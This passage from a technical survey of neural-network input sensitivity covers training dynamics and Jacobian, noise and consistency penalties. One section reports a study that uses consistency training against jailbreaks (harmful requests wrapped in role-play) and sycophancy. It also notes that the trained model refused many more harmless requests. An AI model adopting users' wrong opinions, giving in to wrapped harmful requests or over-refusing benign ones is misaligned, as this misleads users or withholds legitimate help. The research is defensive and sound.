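The three terms come from the loss, the penalty and the batch noise. The first term can have either sign because it depends on the angle between the gradients of the sensitivity and the loss, whereas the same calculation for the loss gives a first term of $-\eta\|\nabla\mathcal L\|^2$, which is never positive.

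Even in a model with one weight, the cross-entropy term can raise or lower the slope of the logit. Suppose the model gives the positive class probability $\mathrm{sigmoid}(wx)$ and is trained on four examples at $x=1$, three positive and one negative. The slope of the logit is $w$, and the gradient of the mean cross-entropy with respect to $w$ is $\mathrm{sigmoid}(w)-\tfrac34$. Gradient descent on this term therefore raises the slope when $w$ is below $\ln 3\approx1.10$ and lowers it when $w$ is above that value.

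The effect of the penalty is more predictable. As noted earlier, scaling all the weights of a bias-free ReLU network with $L$ layers by $\alpha$ scales the logits by $\alpha^L$. If $\mathcal S$ is the norm of the logit Jacobian, it scales in the same way, so $\mathcal S(\alpha\theta)=\alpha^L\mathcal S(\theta)$. Differentiating at $\alpha=1$ gives

$$\langle\nabla\mathcal S,\theta\rangle=L\,\mathcal S,$$

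and the penalty's contribution to the update is $-\eta\beta L\,\mathcal S$. The penalty therefore shrinks the logit Jacobian at a relative rate of $\beta L$ per unit of training time, where time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates.

This rate is usually low. With $\beta=0.0005$, five layers and a learning rate of 0.01, the penalty alone shrinks the Jacobian by 0.0025% per update and would take 40,000 updates to reduce it by a factor of $e$. This decline is slow and smooth, so the penalty cannot by itself explain an irregular curve.

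The cross-entropy term can easily outweigh the weight penalty. In the earlier one-weight classifier with training points at −1 and +1, when $w=1$, the cross-entropy raises the slope at a rate of 0.269, while a penalty with $\lambda=0.001$ lowers it at a rate of only 0.002.

### Overshooting

The formula for $\Delta\mathcal S$ holds for small steps. Larger steps can make sensitivity alternately rise and fall, even without a penalty or noise. The table tracks the model with four examples from $w=0$ under full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 8.

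| Update | Slope of the logit | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6931 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.6269 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.5644 |
| 3 | 1.18 | 0.5629 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 0.5625 |
| 5 | 1.12 | 0.5624 |

The loss falls at every update, but the slope alternately rises and falls. With a learning rate of 0.8, the slope would rise smoothly to 1.10.

The difference depends on the curvature of the loss. If the second derivative near the minimum is $a$, an update with learning rate $\eta$ changes a displacement $u$ from the minimum to $(1-\eta a)u$. Here $a=3/16$, so a learning rate of 8 gives a factor of −0.5, and each update lands on the other side of the minimum at half the distance. If the learning rate is above about 10.7, $\eta a$ exceeds 2 and each update lands further from the minimum than the last.

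In full-batch gradient descent on neural networks, the sharpness of the loss tends to reach this threshold by itself and settle near $2/\eta$. Cohen and colleagues (2021), who named this regime the edge of stability, found that the loss then rises and falls over short periods but still decreases over longer ones. The weights jump back and forth along the sharpest direction, so any sensitivity measure that changes along that direction should rise and fall with them. In full-batch training one update is one epoch, so the alternation would appear from one epoch to the next. The link to sensitivity is an inference, since Cohen and colleagues studied the loss and its sharpness rather than sensitivity to the input.

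The edge of stability also places a ceiling on sensitivity at the training inputs, though a weak one. With two classes, let $f$ be the gap between the logits and $p_i$ the probability of the correct class for example $i$. When the network fits its $N$ training examples well, the main part of the loss's matrix of second derivatives is

$$G=\frac1N\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i)^\top .$$

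No term in this sum has a negative eigenvalue, so the largest eigenvalue of $G$ is at least as large as the largest eigenvalue of each term, $p_i(1-p_i)\|\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\|^2/N$. If the sharpness stays at or below $2/\eta$, this limits the size of the weight gradient at every training input.

The earlier first-layer inequality between a logit's weight gradient and its input gradient also holds for the gap $f$, so

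$$\|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|_2\ \le\ \frac{\|W_1\|_2}{\|x_i\|_2}\sqrt{\frac{2N}{\eta\,p_i(1-p_i)}} .$$

Doubling the learning rate lowers this ceiling by a factor of $\sqrt2$ if the first layer's norm stays the same. But the ceiling rises without limit as the network becomes confident, because $p_i(1-p_i)$ tends to zero. Low sharpness under cross-entropy therefore does not indicate low logit sensitivity. In the classifier with points at −1 and +1, raising $w$ from 1 to 10 makes the logit ten times as steep but reduces the sharpness from 0.197 to 0.000045.

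### Noise from small batches

Suppose SGD trains the model on four examples, one per update, with a learning rate of 0.1. At the minimum, $w=1.10$, the full gradient is zero, but the gradient for each example is not. An update on a positive example raises the slope by 0.025, and an update on the negative one lowers it by 0.075.

If every epoch uses each example once, three rises and one fall cancel almost exactly by the end of the epoch. If the program instead draws examples at random with replacement, the change over four updates has a standard deviation of about 0.087, or 8% of the slope. The sampling method therefore affects how irregular a curve looks, even at the same learning rate and batch size.

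Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, models the effect of batch noise on larger networks. The model replaces the separate updates with a continuous random process, in which the weights follow the negative gradient and also receive Gaussian noise. The covariance of the noise is that of the single-example gradients divided by the batch size. The model tracks $K$, the layer-product bound on the Lipschitz constant, not the constant itself. In the survey by Luo and colleagues, the relative change in this bound has three parts, which in simplified notation are

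$$\frac{dK}{K}=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}(\mu_\ell+\kappa_\ell)\,dt+\nu\,dB_t,$$

where $t$ is the learning rate times the number of updates and $B_t$ is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk.

The drift $\mu_\ell$ comes from the objective. Let $\sigma_\ell$ be the spectral norm of $W_\ell$, and let $u_\ell$ and $v_\ell$ be the unit vectors for which $W_\ell v_\ell=\sigma_\ell u_\ell$. Then

$$\mu_\ell=-\frac{u_\ell^\top\,(\nabla_{W_\ell}\mathcal L)\,v_\ell}{\sigma_\ell},$$

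which is positive when a step that lowers the loss also increases the layer's largest stretch. If the objective includes the L2 penalty, the penalty's gradient $\beta W_\ell$ contributes $-\beta$ for each layer and $-\beta L$ in total. This is the same rate as for the actual Jacobian of a network without biases.

The second part, $\kappa_\ell$, is growth caused by the noise. It is never negative, because the spectral norm is a convex function of the weights, and random changes with mean zero never lower the average of a convex function. The third part, with strength $\nu$, is random fluctuation and can be positive or negative. A larger batch or a lower learning rate reduces both noise effects relative to the drift.

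The contribution of $\kappa_\ell$ is always upward, but the bound as a whole can still fall if the drift is negative enough, for instance under a strong penalty. Luo and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they conclude from the sign of $\kappa_\ell$ that the bound increases irreversibly.

Growth in the bound also does not imply growth in sensitivity. Consider a network with one input, two hidden units that stay active and one output, where both layers have weights $(1,0)$. Its slope and $K$ are both 1. Now add 0.1 or −0.1 at random to the second weight of each layer. Every outcome lengthens both weight vectors and raises $K$ to 1.01. But the vectors are no better aligned, and the slope becomes 1.01 or 0.99 with equal probability, so its average stays at 1.

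The measured Jacobian norm and the layer-product bound also grow at different rates in large networks. In Khromov and Singh's ResNet50 runs on ImageNet, the fitted trends imply that between epochs 60 and 90 the largest Jacobian norm over the sampled images rose by about 22%, while the layer-product bound rose roughly 19-fold. Label noise may move the two in opposite directions. Luo and colleagues report that noisier labels reduce the bound, whereas Khromov and Singh found that random labels raised the measured Jacobian norm for as long as the network could memorise them. The experiments used different networks, so the difference may have another cause.

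The Iris runs also fit the model's assumptions poorly. Luo and colleagues justify the Gaussian noise with the central limit theorem, which needs large batches, but they also assume that the batch is much smaller than the dataset. It is hard to meet both conditions with 150 flowers. They describe training with small batches as poorly understood.

Another assumption is that the noise in different layers is uncorrelated. This assumption is false even in the two-layer network $b\max(0,ax)$, where the gradients with respect to $a$ and $b$ are $b$ and $a$ times the same number. The model is useful for separating the forces that act on a weight norm, but it does not yet explain the curves of Wang and colleagues.

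### Jumps when a ReLU switches

The formula for $\Delta\mathcal S$ also assumes that sensitivity changes smoothly with the weights, but the Jacobian of a ReLU network at a fixed input jumps whenever a weight change switches a hidden unit on or off.

In Network A from the worked example, the first logit is $z_1=3\max(0,x_1)+2\max(0,x_1-2)$. At the input $(1,1)$, the second of these units is off. Suppose training gradually lowers its threshold from 2 to below 1. When the threshold passes 1, the slope of $z_1$ at this input jumps from 3 to 5, and the Frobenius norm of the logit Jacobian jumps from 3.04 to 5.02, a 65% rise in local sensitivity. The logits do not jump, because a unit at its threshold contributes zero, so the cross-entropy does not jump either.

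Box volume responds more gradually because it covers a range of inputs. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the unit starts to widen the box when its threshold falls below 1.1. The volume then rises continuously from 0.06 to 0.10 as the threshold falls to 0.9. With a smaller $\epsilon$, the same rise happens over a shorter stretch of training and looks more like a jump.

Averaging over many inputs smooths these jumps, since different inputs usually cross a unit's threshold at different times. The largest Jacobian norm in a dataset is smoothed less because it depends on a single input, and the input with the largest norm can change from one epoch to the next.

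### How the measure magnifies movement

Box volume is the product of the interval widths, so modest changes in width can look large on a plot. If every interval becomes 1.5 times wider, the volume grows by a factor of $1.5^3\approx3.4$ with the three outputs of an Iris classifier, and by $1.5^{10}\approx58$ with ten outputs.

Averaging over the dataset can magnify movement further, because inputs with wide intervals dominate the average. Suppose one of the 150 flowers has intervals five times as wide as any other flower's. Its volume is 125 times that of any other flower and makes up 46% of the total. If its intervals then widen by a factor of 1.5 and nothing else changes, the average more than doubles.

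The estimation method may also contribute. Wang and colleagues compared their dual estimate of box volume, which takes less computation, with the exact solver's result on nearly 200 Iris networks. The two were close for most networks, but the dual estimate was occasionally far too large. If the training curves used it, an isolated spike could be an estimation error.

Sampling causes a similar problem for Jacobian norms. Khromov and Singh calculated the largest norm for a trained ResNet18 in each of many random subsets of ImageNet. With 200,000 images per subset, this maximum averaged 249, with a standard deviation of 21. A researcher who drew a new subset after every epoch would therefore see fluctuations of about this size even if the network had stopped changing. Khromov and Singh avoided this in their ResNet50 runs by using the same subset throughout.

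### Steady growth in longer runs

Other training curves have a clear trend. Khromov and Singh trained fully connected networks with one hidden layer on MNIST1D, using cross-entropy and no explicit regularisation. Over 83,000 epochs, the largest Jacobian norm at the training inputs grew 63-fold in networks with 256 hidden units, compared with the 40-fold growth mentioned earlier for 65,536 units. Both figures are averages of four runs. The table shows the norm during training for one of the 256-unit networks.

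| Epoch | Largest Jacobian norm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 1.34 |
| 2,000 | 3.76 |
| 5,000 | 7.97 |
| 10,000 | 9.93 |
| 50,000 | 19.39 |

Sensitivity may rise partly because cross-entropy rewards larger logits. This cannot be the only reason, because Khromov and Singh saw a similar rise with squared-error loss, which does not reward larger logits.

Sensitivity can rise steadily over thousands of epochs and still fall between neighbouring ones. After the first 2,500 epochs, the average norm in the smaller networks grew roughly as the number of epochs to the power 0.46, which at epoch 10,000 is about 0.0046% per epoch. Any fluctuation larger than that can make sensitivity fall from one epoch to the next. Averaging over four runs and plotting tens of thousands of epochs both hide much of this movement.

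The lack of any trend in the Iris runs is harder to reconcile with these results. If all three output intervals had widened 63-fold, the box volume would have grown by a factor of about 250,000, which would dominate any plot. The Iris runs may have been too short for such growth, or the penalty may have stopped it, leaving only fluctuations around a roughly constant level. Neither explanation has direct support, and weight decay does not always remove the trend. In the ResNet50 runs, sensitivity still rose after epoch 60 with a decay strength of 0.0001. Khromov and Singh measured those networks only once every ten epochs for most of training, so they could have missed smaller rises and falls.

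### How the learning rate limits growth

The learning rate limits how far sensitivity can move in one update. Khromov and Singh argue that an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant grows in proportion to $B\eta T$, where $B$ is the largest gradient norm, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $T$ is the number of updates. Their proof has a gap because it bounds the difference between the outputs at two inputs and then divides by the largest distance between any two inputs in the data. The ratio can be larger for inputs that are closer together, so the proof limits how widely the outputs can spread but doesn't limit how steep the network can become.

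A bound on the slope has to use the mixed derivative of the logits with respect to both weights and input. Let $M$ be the largest norm of this derivative along the path of training, $J_t$ the logit Jacobian at a fixed input after $t$ updates, and $g_t$ the gradient used in update $t$. As long as no ReLU switches at that input,

$$\|J_T\|\ \le\ \|J_0\|+M\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_t\,\|g_t\| .$$

For a given gradient, halving the learning rate halves the largest change an update can cause. But it does not limit the final sensitivity, because training can continue for twice as many updates.

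Before training a network with 256 hidden units, Khromov and Singh measured its mixed derivative at 470 training inputs and found a largest norm of 4.7. The network's largest Jacobian norm rose from 0.37 to 24.2 during training. If $M$ had stayed at 4.7 and no ReLU had switched, the weights would have had to move a distance of at least 5.1 to produce this rise. But $M$ changes with the weights, so its initial value does not bound later growth.

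Changes in the learning rate also affect the shape of a curve plotted against epochs. The MNIST1D runs raised the learning rate linearly over the first 2,500 epochs, so their first 2,000 epochs covered only as much training time (learning rate times updates) as 800 epochs at the full rate. A sudden drop in the learning rate reduces the batch noise, slows the drift per epoch and raises the sharpness threshold of $2/\eta$, so sensitivity could either settle or start to climb. Khromov and Singh leave the effect of large learning rates to future work.

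### Separating the explanations

The evidence for these mechanisms differs in kind, and none of it comes from the Iris runs themselves.

| Possible cause | Support so far | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and penalty acting in different directions | Follows from the update rule | How large each term was in the Iris runs |
| Overshooting | Proved in small models; measured for the loss and its sharpness | Whether input sensitivity oscillates too |
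| Batch noise | Derived for the layer-product bound, under strong assumptions | Its effect on actual sensitivity |
| ReLU switching | Follows from the network's formula | How often it causes large jumps |
| Estimation error | Measured on nearly 200 Iris networks | Which method produced the curves |

An experiment on Iris could distinguish between these explanations. The exact solver is practical at this scale, since Wang and colleagues applied it to each of the 763 minima they found. Researchers would train several networks, save the weights after every update, and compute the exact box volume, the dual estimate, the average interval width and the logit Jacobian for each saved set. A spike in the dual estimate alone would point to estimation error. A spike in the volume with only a small change in the widths would come from multiplying the widths together.

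Training first with the full dataset for every update and a very low learning rate would remove batch noise and almost all overshooting. Any remaining rises and falls in sensitivity would come from the loss, the penalty or ReLU units switching on and off. Repeating the runs without the penalty and recording which units are active would separate these three causes.

Raising the learning rate while keeping the full batch would then test for overshooting. If overshooting is the cause, sensitivity should start to alternate between rising and falling when the sharpness reaches about $2/\eta$. To test for noise, the researchers would return to the low learning rate and train on small batches from the same initial weights, changing only the order of the examples between runs. Changes in sensitivity caused by batch noise would differ between runs, while those caused by the objective would recur at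 about the same point in each. Recording the margins as well would show which rises in sensitivity bring the decision boundary closer to the data and which only reflect larger logits.

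## Penalties on output change close to each training input

The most direct way to lower sensitivity is to add a term for it to the loss, namely the squared length of a derivative with respect to the input, taken at each training point:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[-\log p_{y_i}(x_i)+\frac{\mu}{2}\,\|D(x_i)\|^2\Big].$$

Here $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $D$ can be the derivative of the loss, the probabilities or the logits. These three derivatives behave very differently once the network is confident.

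### From the loss gradient to the Jacobian

Drucker and LeCun proposed the first version in 1991 and published a longer study in 1992. They penalised the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and called the method double backpropagation, because training backpropagates once to compute this gradient and again to differentiate the penalty with respect to the weights. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017) report in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* that Drucker and LeCun had to work out the derivatives by hand, which limited them to networks with two hidden layers. Other groups later reinvented the method several times.

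Rifai and colleagues (2011) instead trained a contractive autoencoder, which compresses an input into a hidden code and reconstructs the input from it, with a penalty on the squared Frobenius norm of the code's Jacobian. Gu and Rigazio (2014) proposed the same penalty on a classifier's outputs as a defence against adversarial examples, but found that it needed too much computation and penalised each layer's Jacobian separately. Sokolić and colleagues (2017) computed the full Jacobian, which takes more computation as the number of classes grows. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018) applied Jacobian regularisation to adversarial robustness, and Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, gave a version that needs little computation and analysed its error.

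The loss gradient and the Jacobian are closely related. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is $p-y$, the probabilities minus the labels, so by the chain rule

$$\nabla_x \ell = J^\top(p-y),$$

where $J$ is the logit Jacobian. The loss gradient is therefore the Jacobian weighted by the network's errors. When the network fits an example well, $p-y$ is close to zero and the penalty nearly disappears, however steep the logits are. Varga and colleagues suspect that this is why the loss-gradient penalty needed careful tuning in their experiments. Its best strength was 50 on a small MNIST training set and 1 on a small CIFAR-10 set.

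### How a penalty can reward steeper logits

A penalty on the probability Jacobian fades in the same way. In the earlier one-weight classifier, $p=\mathrm{sigmoid}(wx)$, the slope of the probability at the training points falls as $w$ increases beyond about 1.54. Beyond that point, training can reduce the penalty by making the logit steeper.

| $w$ (slope of the logit) | Slope of the probability at $x=1$ | Slope of the loss at $x=1$ (absolute value) |
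|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.210 | 0.238 |
| 4 | 0.071 | 0.072 |
| 8 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 |

Suppose the loss includes 10 times the squared slope of the probability. If gradient descent starts from $w=1$, the penalty outweighs the cross-entropy and the weight settles near 0.38. If it starts from $w=2$, both terms push the weight up. The weight grows there at a rate of 0.35, compared with 0.12 from cross-entropy alone, and it keeps growing indefinitely. The threshold between these outcomes is near $w=1.26$, so with the same data and penalty, the starting weight determines whether the logit ends up flatter or steeper than it would without the penalty.

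Penalising the slope of the logit avoids this, because the penalty $w^2$ always grows with $w$. It is identical to the L2 penalty in this model, so it always keeps the weight finite.

Experiments also slightly favour penalising logits over probabilities. With 2,000 MNIST training images, Varga and colleagues got a test accuracy of 97.76% with a penalty on the full logit Jacobian and 97.63% with one on the full probability Jacobian, a difference that was not statistically significant. An estimated version of the logit penalty reached 97.79%, which was significantly better than the probability penalty. These figures are accuracies, so they don't show whether the probability penalty made any network's logits steeper.

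The logit penalty has a different weakness, because training can lower it by shrinking all the logits together, which leaves every certified radius unchanged. Cross-entropy limits this shrinking because it rises as the margins get smaller. For a given margin, the two terms together are lowest when the slope at the training inputs is as small as possible, so minimising both does improve the ratio of margin to slope.

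### Estimating the Jacobian with random projections

The exact penalty requires one backward pass for each logit, so a classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes would need 1,000 of them at every update. A random projection needs only one. For a batch of training inputs and $C$ classes, the procedure of Hoffman and colleagues is:

1. Run the network forward to obtain the logits $z$ of each input.
2. For each input, draw $C$ independent standard Gaussian numbers and divide them by the length of the vector they form. This gives a unit vector $v$ in a random direction in output space.
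3. Compute the single number $v\cdot z$ and backpropagate it to the input. The result is $J^\top v$.
4. Square the length of $J^\top v$ and multiply by $C$.
5. Average over the batch, multiply by $\mu/2$, add the result to the cross-entropy and differentiate the total with respect to the weights.

The factor $C$ is needed because a random unit vector has, on average, $1/C$ of its squared length in each coordinate. Hence $\mathbb E[vv^\top]=I/C$ and

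$$C\;\mathbb E\,\|J^\top v\|^2=\mathrm{Tr}(JJ^\top)=\|J\|_F^2 .$$

For network A from the worked example, the squared norm at $(1,1)$ is 9.25. A single projection gives a value between 0.5, when $v$ points along the second logit, and 18, when it points along the first. The average over all directions is exactly 9.25.

This noisy estimate is good enough because its errors largely cancel within a batch. Hoffman and colleagues show that the variance of one estimate, divided by the square of its mean, is at most $2(C-1)/(C+2)$, which is below 2 for any number of classes $C$. With ten classes, the standard deviation can be up to 122% of the true value for one input, but only about 12% for the average over 100 inputs with similar norms. In their MNIST runs, networks trained with one projection had almost the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as networks trained with the exact penalty.

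Step 3 adds one backward pass to each update, and step 5 must also differentiate through that pass. Training took about 1.3 times as long as with ordinary SGD for a small MNIST network and about twice as long for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

Inside a linear region, the Jacobian of a ReLU network does not depend on the biases, so the penalty gives the biases no gradient, as Varga and colleagues point out. A small change in a bias can switch a hidden unit on and make the Jacobian jump, as in the earlier example with network A, but the penalty's gradient does not reflect this until the unit has switched. Varga and colleagues saw no optimisation problems that they could attribute to such jumps, and suggest that a single update rarely switches many units.

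### What Jacobian penalties achieve

Hoffman and colleagues trained convolutional networks with cross-entropy and different regularisers, five runs each, and measured the Frobenius norm of the logit Jacobian on test images.

| Regulariser | MNIST accuracy | MNIST Jacobian norm | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 32.9 | 76.8% | 115.1 |
| L2 penalty | 99.2% | 4.6 | 77.8% | 29.4 |
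| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 | 80.7% | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 | 75.4% | 4.0 |
| All three | 99.1% | 1.2 | 78.6% | 5.2 |

The second row shows results for the standard objective. Adding an L2 penalty to cross-entropy lowered average logit sensitivity about sevenfold on MNIST and fourfold on CIFAR-10, while the Jacobian penalty lowered it about 30-fold on both. The Jacobian penalty did not measurably reduce accuracy on MNIST, but reduced it by 1.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Dropout gave the most accurate and the most sensitive CIFAR-10 network, so accuracy is a poor guide to sensitivity here.

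Part of the 30-fold reduction probably comes from smaller logits. Attacks are a better measure of the gain in robustness, since rescaling the logits does not move the decision boundary. By strengthening the penalty, Hoffman and colleagues could typically double the distance an attack had to move an image to change the prediction, without much loss of accuracy. This is a real improvement, but far smaller than 30-fold. In their plots of random planes through test images, the L2 penalty smoothed the decision boundaries without necessarily moving them away from the image, whereas the Jacobian penalty pushed them outwards.

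On MNIST, the penalty alone outperformed adversarial training, but that baseline was weak because it used a one-step attack that changed each pixel by at most 1% of the brightness range. On ImageNet, with a single run per setting, the penalty improved resistance to attacks but did not visibly improve resistance to random noise. The lack of improvement against noise is odd because the penalty measures the average effect of noise. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the standard network was already robust to it.

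Varga and colleagues tried to improve accuracy and succeeded mostly when data were scarce. With 2,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the projected logit penalty raised test accuracy from 55.6% to 59.2%. With the full training set and data augmentation, it brought no clear gain at any strength and lowered accuracy from 93.7% to 93.0% at a strength of 0.01. Accuracy reached 94.1% with the loss-gradient penalty in that setting, but each figure for the full training set comes from one run.

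### Training with noisy inputs

Adding random noise to the training inputs penalises a derivative without computing one. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, established the connection for small noise. Take a network with one output $f$, a target $y$ and squared error, and add Gaussian noise $\delta$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate. If $g$ is the gradient of $f$ with respect to the input and $Q$ its matrix of second derivatives, then

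$$f(x+\delta)\approx f+g^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top Q\,\delta .$$

Substituting this into the squared error and averaging over the noise removes the terms that are linear in $\delta$ and leaves

$$\mathbb E\,\tfrac12\big(f(x+\delta)-y\big)^2\approx\tfrac12(f-y)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\Big[\|g\|^2+(f-y)\,\mathrm{Tr}\,Q\Big].$$

The term with $Q$ is awkward as a penalty because it has no lower bound. But a network that minimises squared error outputs the average target for each input, so $f-y$ averages to zero there and the term drops out to this order in $\sigma$. This leaves $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\|g\|^2$, or $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\|J\|_F^2$ with several outputs, which is the Jacobian penalty with $\mu=\sigma^2$.

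Cross-entropy changes the result. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, show that the leading term becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(J^\top HJ\big),\qquad H_{kj}=p_k\,\mathbf 1[k=j]-p_kp_j ,$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. Under squared error $H$ is the identity matrix. Under cross-entropy every entry tends to zero as one probability approaches 1, so the penalty fades on confidently classified inputs. In the one-weight classifier the trace is $w^2p(1-p)$, which peaks at 0.44 near $w=2.4$ and has fallen to 0.02 by $w=8$. Noise therefore resists steep logits for longer than a penalty on the probability slope does, but eventually it too rewards them.

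The formula gives only the leading term of the effect of small noise. In networks with 256 neurons per layer and noise added to every layer except the output, Camuto and colleagues found that this term was larger than all the higher-order terms together, at initialisation and during the first 100 updates. Throughout training, networks trained with the explicit penalty had similar test losses to networks trained with noise. Larger noise can carry an input across the decision boundary, where a confident network has a high loss, so steep logits can then raise the loss even if the leading term is small.

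### Consistency between an input and an altered copy

Consistency objectives compare the outputs for two versions of an input and penalise the difference. They need no label, so they also work on unlabelled data. In virtual adversarial training, which Miyato and colleagues developed, the altered copy is the input plus the perturbation $r$ of length $\epsilon$ that changes the class probabilities most. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For small $r$,

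$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+r)\big)\approx\tfrac12\,r^\top J^\top HJ\,r .$$

This is the same matrix as in the noise penalty. Noise penalises its trace, the sum of the sensitivities in all directions, whereas virtual adversarial training penalises its largest eigenvalue, the sensitivity in the worst direction. To find that direction, the program takes a tiny step in a random direction, computes the gradient of the divergence there and uses the direction of that gradient, repeating if necessary.

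Since $H$ is the same, this penalty also shrinks as the network becomes more confident, unless $\epsilon$ is large enough. In the one-weight classifier, with the input at $x=1$ and the boundary at zero, the divergence tends to zero as $w$ grows if $\epsilon$ is below 1, but it grows with $w$ if $\epsilon$ is above 1, because the altered copy then lies on the other side of the boundary.

Text has no equivalent of a tiny perturbation, so for language models the altered copy is a reworded or extended prompt. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, a study from Google DeepMind, used this approach against two failures. In sycophancy, a model adopts a user's wrong opinion. In a jailbreak, it answers a harmful request that it would normally refuse, because the request comes wrapped in role-play or other distracting text. They compared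 two methods, both of which pair a clean prompt with a wrapped one:

- Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, works on outputs. The model first answers the clean prompt. Fine-tuning then trains it with ordinary cross-entropy to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt.
- Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's internal values. It penalises the squared distance between the activations that the two prompts produce, averaged over all layers and over the tokens at the end that both prompts share. The activations for the clean prompt come from the original model and stay fixed.

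A preliminary test suggested that internal consistency could help. Irpan and colleagues copied the clean prompt's activations into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it processed the wrapped prompt. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copying. Copying the activations at a single layer raised the rate to 65%.

After training, the two methods did about equally well on sycophancy. Gemma 3 27B avoided it in 79.5% of cases with BCT and 80.1% with ACT, up from 67.8%, and its accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions rose slightly. Gemini 2.5 Flash was already at 86.0% and reached 89.2% with BCT, while its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 89.1%. On jailbreaks the methods differed much more:

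| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Before | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, ClearHarm | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% |
| Successful attacks, WildguardTest | 47.2% | 24.0% | 8.4% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 89.5% | 81.4% | 77.9% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 95.2% | 73.1% |

BCT stopped most attacks, but the model also refused many more harmless requests. These requests deliberately resemble harmful ones, so the increase in refusals should be smaller in everyday use. The sets are also small, with 86 and 105 prompts, so the margins of error reach about nine percentage points. Some of the increase comes from how Irpan and colleagues chose among training runs, since milder settings led to fewer refusals but were somewhat less safe. The researchers expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would help.

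BCT trains the model towards a fixed answer, so the model can lower the loss only by making that answer more likely after the wrapped prompt. This avoids the loophole in the saturated penalties, but it does not make the model less sensitive internally. In Gemma 3 4B, the distance between the activations on the clean and wrapped prompts rose during BCT, even as the answers became more consistent. Consistency helps only if the original answer is good, so Irpan and colleagues kept only those jailbreak pairs in which the model refused the clean request. Otherwise, training could have made the model consistently unsafe.

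### Away from the training inputs

All these methods control the output only at the training inputs or at chosen alterations of them, and guarantee nothing about it elsewhere. In the one-dimensional example with training points at −1 and +1, consider a logit gap that equals −2 up to $x=0.97$, rises in a straight line to 2 at $x=0.99$ and stays there. It has the same cross-entropy as $f(x)=2x$, and every derivative penalty at the two training points is zero. The logit penalty is therefore lower for this function than for $2x$, although its slope reaches 200 and its boundary lies only 0.02 from a training point. The L2 penalty would discourage this function, but as shown earlier, that protection is reliable only for networks with a single input.

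Varga and colleagues argue that gradient descent does not find such functions in practice. They trained a network with five hidden layers on 100 noisy samples of $\sin(5x)$ and penalised the slope only at the samples. The learned function became smoother everywhere, and at the best penalty strength its squared error on a fine grid was a tenth of the error without a penalty. To check that the network could produce a step-like fit, they added a copy of each sample, shifted by 0.001 with the same target value, and the network fitted the copies too.

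The experiment shows that training can make the function smooth beyond the samples, but it is an easy case. A hundred points between −1 and 1 lie about 0.02 apart, so the function has little room to vary sharply between them. Images have hundreds or thousands of input coordinates, and most of the space around each training image contains no other training images. The attacks of Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the benefit extends some distance beyond the samples for images too. However, a failed attack does not prove that no perturbation of that size would change the prediction.

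## Penalties on the worst output change within a fixed input range

Wang and colleagues penalise the box volume of the logits to control the output around each training input as well as at it. Exact intervals for the logits can take hours to compute for a network with a few thousand neurons, so training uses wider intervals. The method for computing these comes from *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017), where it serves a different objective.

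### From an input box to a penalty

For each training image, the calculation has five steps:

1. Let every pixel vary in either direction by up to 5% of its range in the dataset.
2. Replace each ReLU that could be on or off within this box with a set of linear constraints.
3. Use the constraints to find a lower bound $\underline z_k$ and an upper bound $\overline z_k$ on each logit.
4. Multiply the widths $\overline z_k-\underline z_k$ of all the intervals.
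5. Multiply the result by 0.000001 and add it to the standard objective.

The full objective is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[-\log p_{y_i}(x_i)+10^{-6}\prod_{k=1}^{m}\big(\overline z_k(x_i)-\underline z_k(x_i)\big)\Big]+\lambda\sum_{\ell}\|W_\ell\|_F^2 ,$$

and every part of it has a gradient with respect to the weights.

For step 2, suppose the input $a$ to a ReLU lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive. The output $h=\max(0,a)$ then satisfies

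$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge a,\qquad h\le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(a-l).$$

These constraints describe a triangle that contains the ReLU's graph. A ReLU that stays on or off throughout the box is already linear and needs no replacement.

Finding the least value of a logit under linear constraints is a linear program. Solving one for every logit and image would take too long, but every linear program has a companion problem, its dual. Any allowed choice of the dual's variables gives a value no greater than the original minimum, so a single good choice provides a valid lower bound without any solving. Wong and Kolter showed that evaluating the dual takes one backward pass through a slightly modified network. Their fixed choice of variables amounts to confining each uncertain ReLU between two parallel lines:

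$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,a\ \le\ h\ \le\ \frac{u}{u-l}\,(a-l).$$

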